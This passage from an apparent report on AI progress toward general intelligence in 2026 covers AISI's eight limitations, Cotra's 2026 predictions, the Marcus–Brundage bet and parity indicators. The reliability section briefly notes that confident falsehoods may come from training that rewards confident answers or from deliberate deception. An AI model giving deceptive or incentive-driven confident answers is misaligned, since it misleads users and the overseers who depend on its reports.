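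Chollet had already shortened his forecast in August 2025, from ten years to five, which would put AGI at about 2030. eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years* says he did so because he had seen models adapt to new problems instead of reapplying memorized patterns. But he also said that AGI has not arrived as long as people can come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot. That standard is much harder to meet than any single test. If household chores count, they alone would be enough for AI to fail it.

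### Eight limitations from 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In its report *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) identify eight limitations that kept the AI systems of September 2025 from automating most mental work, and they give an indicator of progress for each. The report draws on published research, a workshop and interviews with experts. AISI's October 2025 summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, groups the limitations under six headings. Two of these, reliability and adaptability, seem to cover two limitations each.

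The clearest change is in long tasks. In 2025 people still did better on tasks that took more than a few hours. AISI cited METR's finding that time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, doubled about every seven months, which implied a month-long horizon by 2030. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months and the longest horizon about 27 hours. A working month is roughly 167 hours, so at the new rate models would reach a month-long horizon in the fall of 2027. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that performance in some areas of its own testing was doubling only every eight months.

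Most of the experts thought AI's lack of original insight was a major shortcoming. AI agents built to write scientific papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued dull hypotheses. The indicators that this gap was closing were a higher share of AI hypotheses confirmed by later tests, and AI papers in leading journals. AI has largely overcome this limitation in mathematics, but it is harder to say the same of other fields, since METR's staff found none of the models' ideas for new evaluations useful.

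For tasks that are hard to verify, AISI suggested watching for AI wins in competitions that need human judges, such as essay prizes. The Remote Labor Index provides similar evidence because people judge the work, and its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. AI systems have not visibly improved at choosing between research proposals.

Performance in complex environments, where a worker has to deal with other people and unexpected obstacles, has to be tested in the field. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine, which did not make a profit, and the AI Village project had teams of agents try to raise money for charity. Fable 5.2's eight-day software project was not a test of this kind.

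The two reliability problems are making mistakes and not recognizing them. The top five models still get only 85.8% of very easy questions right on every repeat and variant. Failure to recognize mistakes is harder to track because, as AISI noted, a confident falsehood can also result from training that rewards confident answers, or even from deliberate deception. A lower rate of invented facts may therefore reflect better incentives rather than better self-knowledge. A count of invented facts would also probably miss failures of self-knowledge like Astra's mistake with Epoch AI's blank test results.

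Adaptability covers both absorbing the background of a particular job and continual learning. Tests of memory for long conversations can track how well models absorb a job's background, and models have improved at this by keeping more of their earlier reasoning. For continual learning, AISI suggested looking for methods that let a model adjust its own weights and that work outside the laboratory. Companies still normally fix a model's weights at release, so the lack of continual learning is the limitation that has changed least. Some of the experts thought AI must overcome it to become AGI.

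AISI mainly interviewed people who believed that scaling up language models could be enough for AGI. Experts who expect AGI to require a different approach might have named other limitations, and might not consider overcoming these eight sufficient.

### One forecaster's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who made the Biological Anchors forecast, predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed these predictions as of August 13 in "Hurtling through 2026", on her site Planned Obsolescence (2026).

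| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
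| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Fable finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from how long a child would take. She considers computation the fairest basis for comparison, and estimates that the child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and the model 4 × 10¹¹ per token, so the model would have to produce 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child.

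Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. Whether AI could produce a research paper was harder to judge. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems by August, but several people told Cotra that agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts in October made her generous verdict on this question easier to defend.

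Logistics was the most puzzling area. AI agents seem to have every skill needed to organize a birthday party, yet Cotra found no documented case of one doing so from start to finish. Perhaps setting up the software costs more than anyone wants to spend on a child's party. That explanation works less well for weddings, which people pay planners a lot to organize. Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first wedding planned entirely by AI, and she expected agents' poor reliability and judgment to be a serious problem on a project of that size.

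Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A rough count supports the lower figure. Her odds implied that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by December 31. With about 60% of the time gone, it had done four, counting the two uncertain ones. In a January post on Planned Obsolescence, she had also given 24 hours as her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, only slightly above her forecast, but it had switched to harder tasks.

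The results should be discounted a little because Cotra relied heavily on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to find the evidence, and the two models sometimes gave conflicting answers, as they did about the birthday party. She also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most of what people do. Even so, mathematics was well ahead of her forecast while logistics and video were only roughly on schedule, which fits the view that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check.

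### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Gary Marcus. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Odds of 10 to 1 normally make sense only for someone who is at least 91% sure of winning, but both men have promised to donate their share whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

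A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide who wins, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Each task should require only modest resources, which they put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They excluded physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Brundage could win even if robots still failed at chores.

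The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so the last column below is only an estimate of how each one looks.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | The best model trails people by about 40 points on what pictures and videos imply | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | A whole novel fits into one prompt | Looks achievable |
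| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, with no invented facts | OpenAI's figure for Astra's rate of invented facts is 4.2% | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's turn-based games, but trouble with real-time ones | Partly achievable |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Praise for Astra from a legal software company | Plausible |
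| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Fable 5.2's working prototype of an operating system, not shown to be free of bugs | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor in August | Looks distant |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | The same weakness in writing | Looks distant |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | The Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems | Strong case in mathematics |
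| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | AI systems have formalized very long proofs of their own | Looks achievable |

The evidence on legal briefs is weak because, as Live Science reports, the praise came from a business partner in OpenAI's own announcement. For the proofs, the two men later agreed on an exact test using 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results in formal libraries, or within a few pages' reading of them, and the AI has to get all 20 right. Someone could probably run this test now.

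The discovery task will be harder to judge, partly because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The task also allows little or no human involvement, and an Anthropic researcher worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Most of OpenAI's October results fit that condition better because they came from a single prompt. The $1 million cost limit could also matter. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search used up to 880,000 hours of agents' time, so it would meet the limit only if an agent cost less than about $1.14 an hour.

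The bet between Marcus and Brundage requires AI to do eight of ten tasks, which is a demanding target. Three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-level book, writing an Oscar-level screenplay and making a Nobel-level discovery. Few people could do any of these, and AI would need to do at least one even if it managed the other seven tasks. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Seven would not win the bet, but they could still show more breadth than almost anyone has.

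Marcus's predictions have been roughly right so far. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. When Astra came out in September, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, though three days later he said Astra might manage one or two. In August he had said he would be surprised if AI managed five. By December, a generous judge might pass AI on novels, unfamiliar games, discovery and formal proofs, while a strict one might accept only the proofs.

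### Evidence that the gap is persisting

The clearest sign of a lasting gap would be AI continuing to improve on checkable tasks while stalling on others. Naam sees something like this at OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of task that its agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's results had predicted. But it still grew, and over a slightly longer period the agents got much better at tasks of two to four hours.

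Slow adoption is weaker evidence, because AISI expects that AI may be able to automate most mental work well before companies use it that way. Epoch AI's office test is also a poor guide, because it drops tasks once AI can do them. Cotra's tasks have the opposite bias, because they are easy to specify. Testers can avoid both problems by choosing a representative list of tasks in advance and keeping it unchanged.

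The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also rates AI systems on nine five-level scales, where level 5 is full human equivalence. In its published ratings, systems from late 2024 fall between levels 2 and 3. Rating a current model on the same scales would help show whether the gap has narrowed.

People can also set criteria for their own jobs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho forecast when AI would do each of several tasks well enough on the first try that he would use the result. One task was to recreate the interactive web page for a complex economic model. Claude Code's page worked but was full of factual errors, and Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027. Forecasts like this are valuable because they cover work that no program can grade, and the person judging knows what a good result looks like.

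For AI research, Planned Obsolescence defines parity as the point when the leading AI company would do better to fire all its human technical staff than to give up its AI agents. This measures what the agents contribute to the whole job, including the parts that no benchmark covers.

The table lists the most informative indicators. For several of them, researchers would have to measure human performance before anyone could say that AI had matched it.

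| Indicator | Late 2026 | Reading that would count as parity | Sign that the gap persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects done as well as by the professional | 41.3% | The pass rate of a second professional on the same projects, probably somewhat above 50% | The rate levels off while mathematics keeps improving |
| Easy questions right on every repeat and variant | 85.8% on average for the top five models | People's score under the same conditions, still unknown | Newly written easy questions catch models out as often as before |
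| Simulated household chores completed | About 41% to 45% for leading systems | The success rate of people new to the controls, using the same robot and time limit | Robots improve only on chores they have trained for |
| Task length at 50% success | Up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, a little over two hours at OpenAI | Agents succeed as often as skilled employees on the same workplace tasks | The METR figure keeps doubling and the workplace figure does not |
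| Choosing the better research proposal | About chance for the newest models tested | 77%, the estimate for people | New models stay near 50% |
| Learning on the job | Saved notes and fixed weights | After six months, a model does as well as an employee who started at the same time | Models stop improving after the first few weeks |
| Unfamiliar kinds of task | Up to 100% on ARC Prize's games | The first models tested match people on a new format that nobody chose for being hard for AI | Models reach human level only after months of work on each format |
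| Organizing an event with real guests and suppliers | No documented case by August | Hosts are as satisfied as with a human planner, at a similar cost | A person still has to step in regularly |
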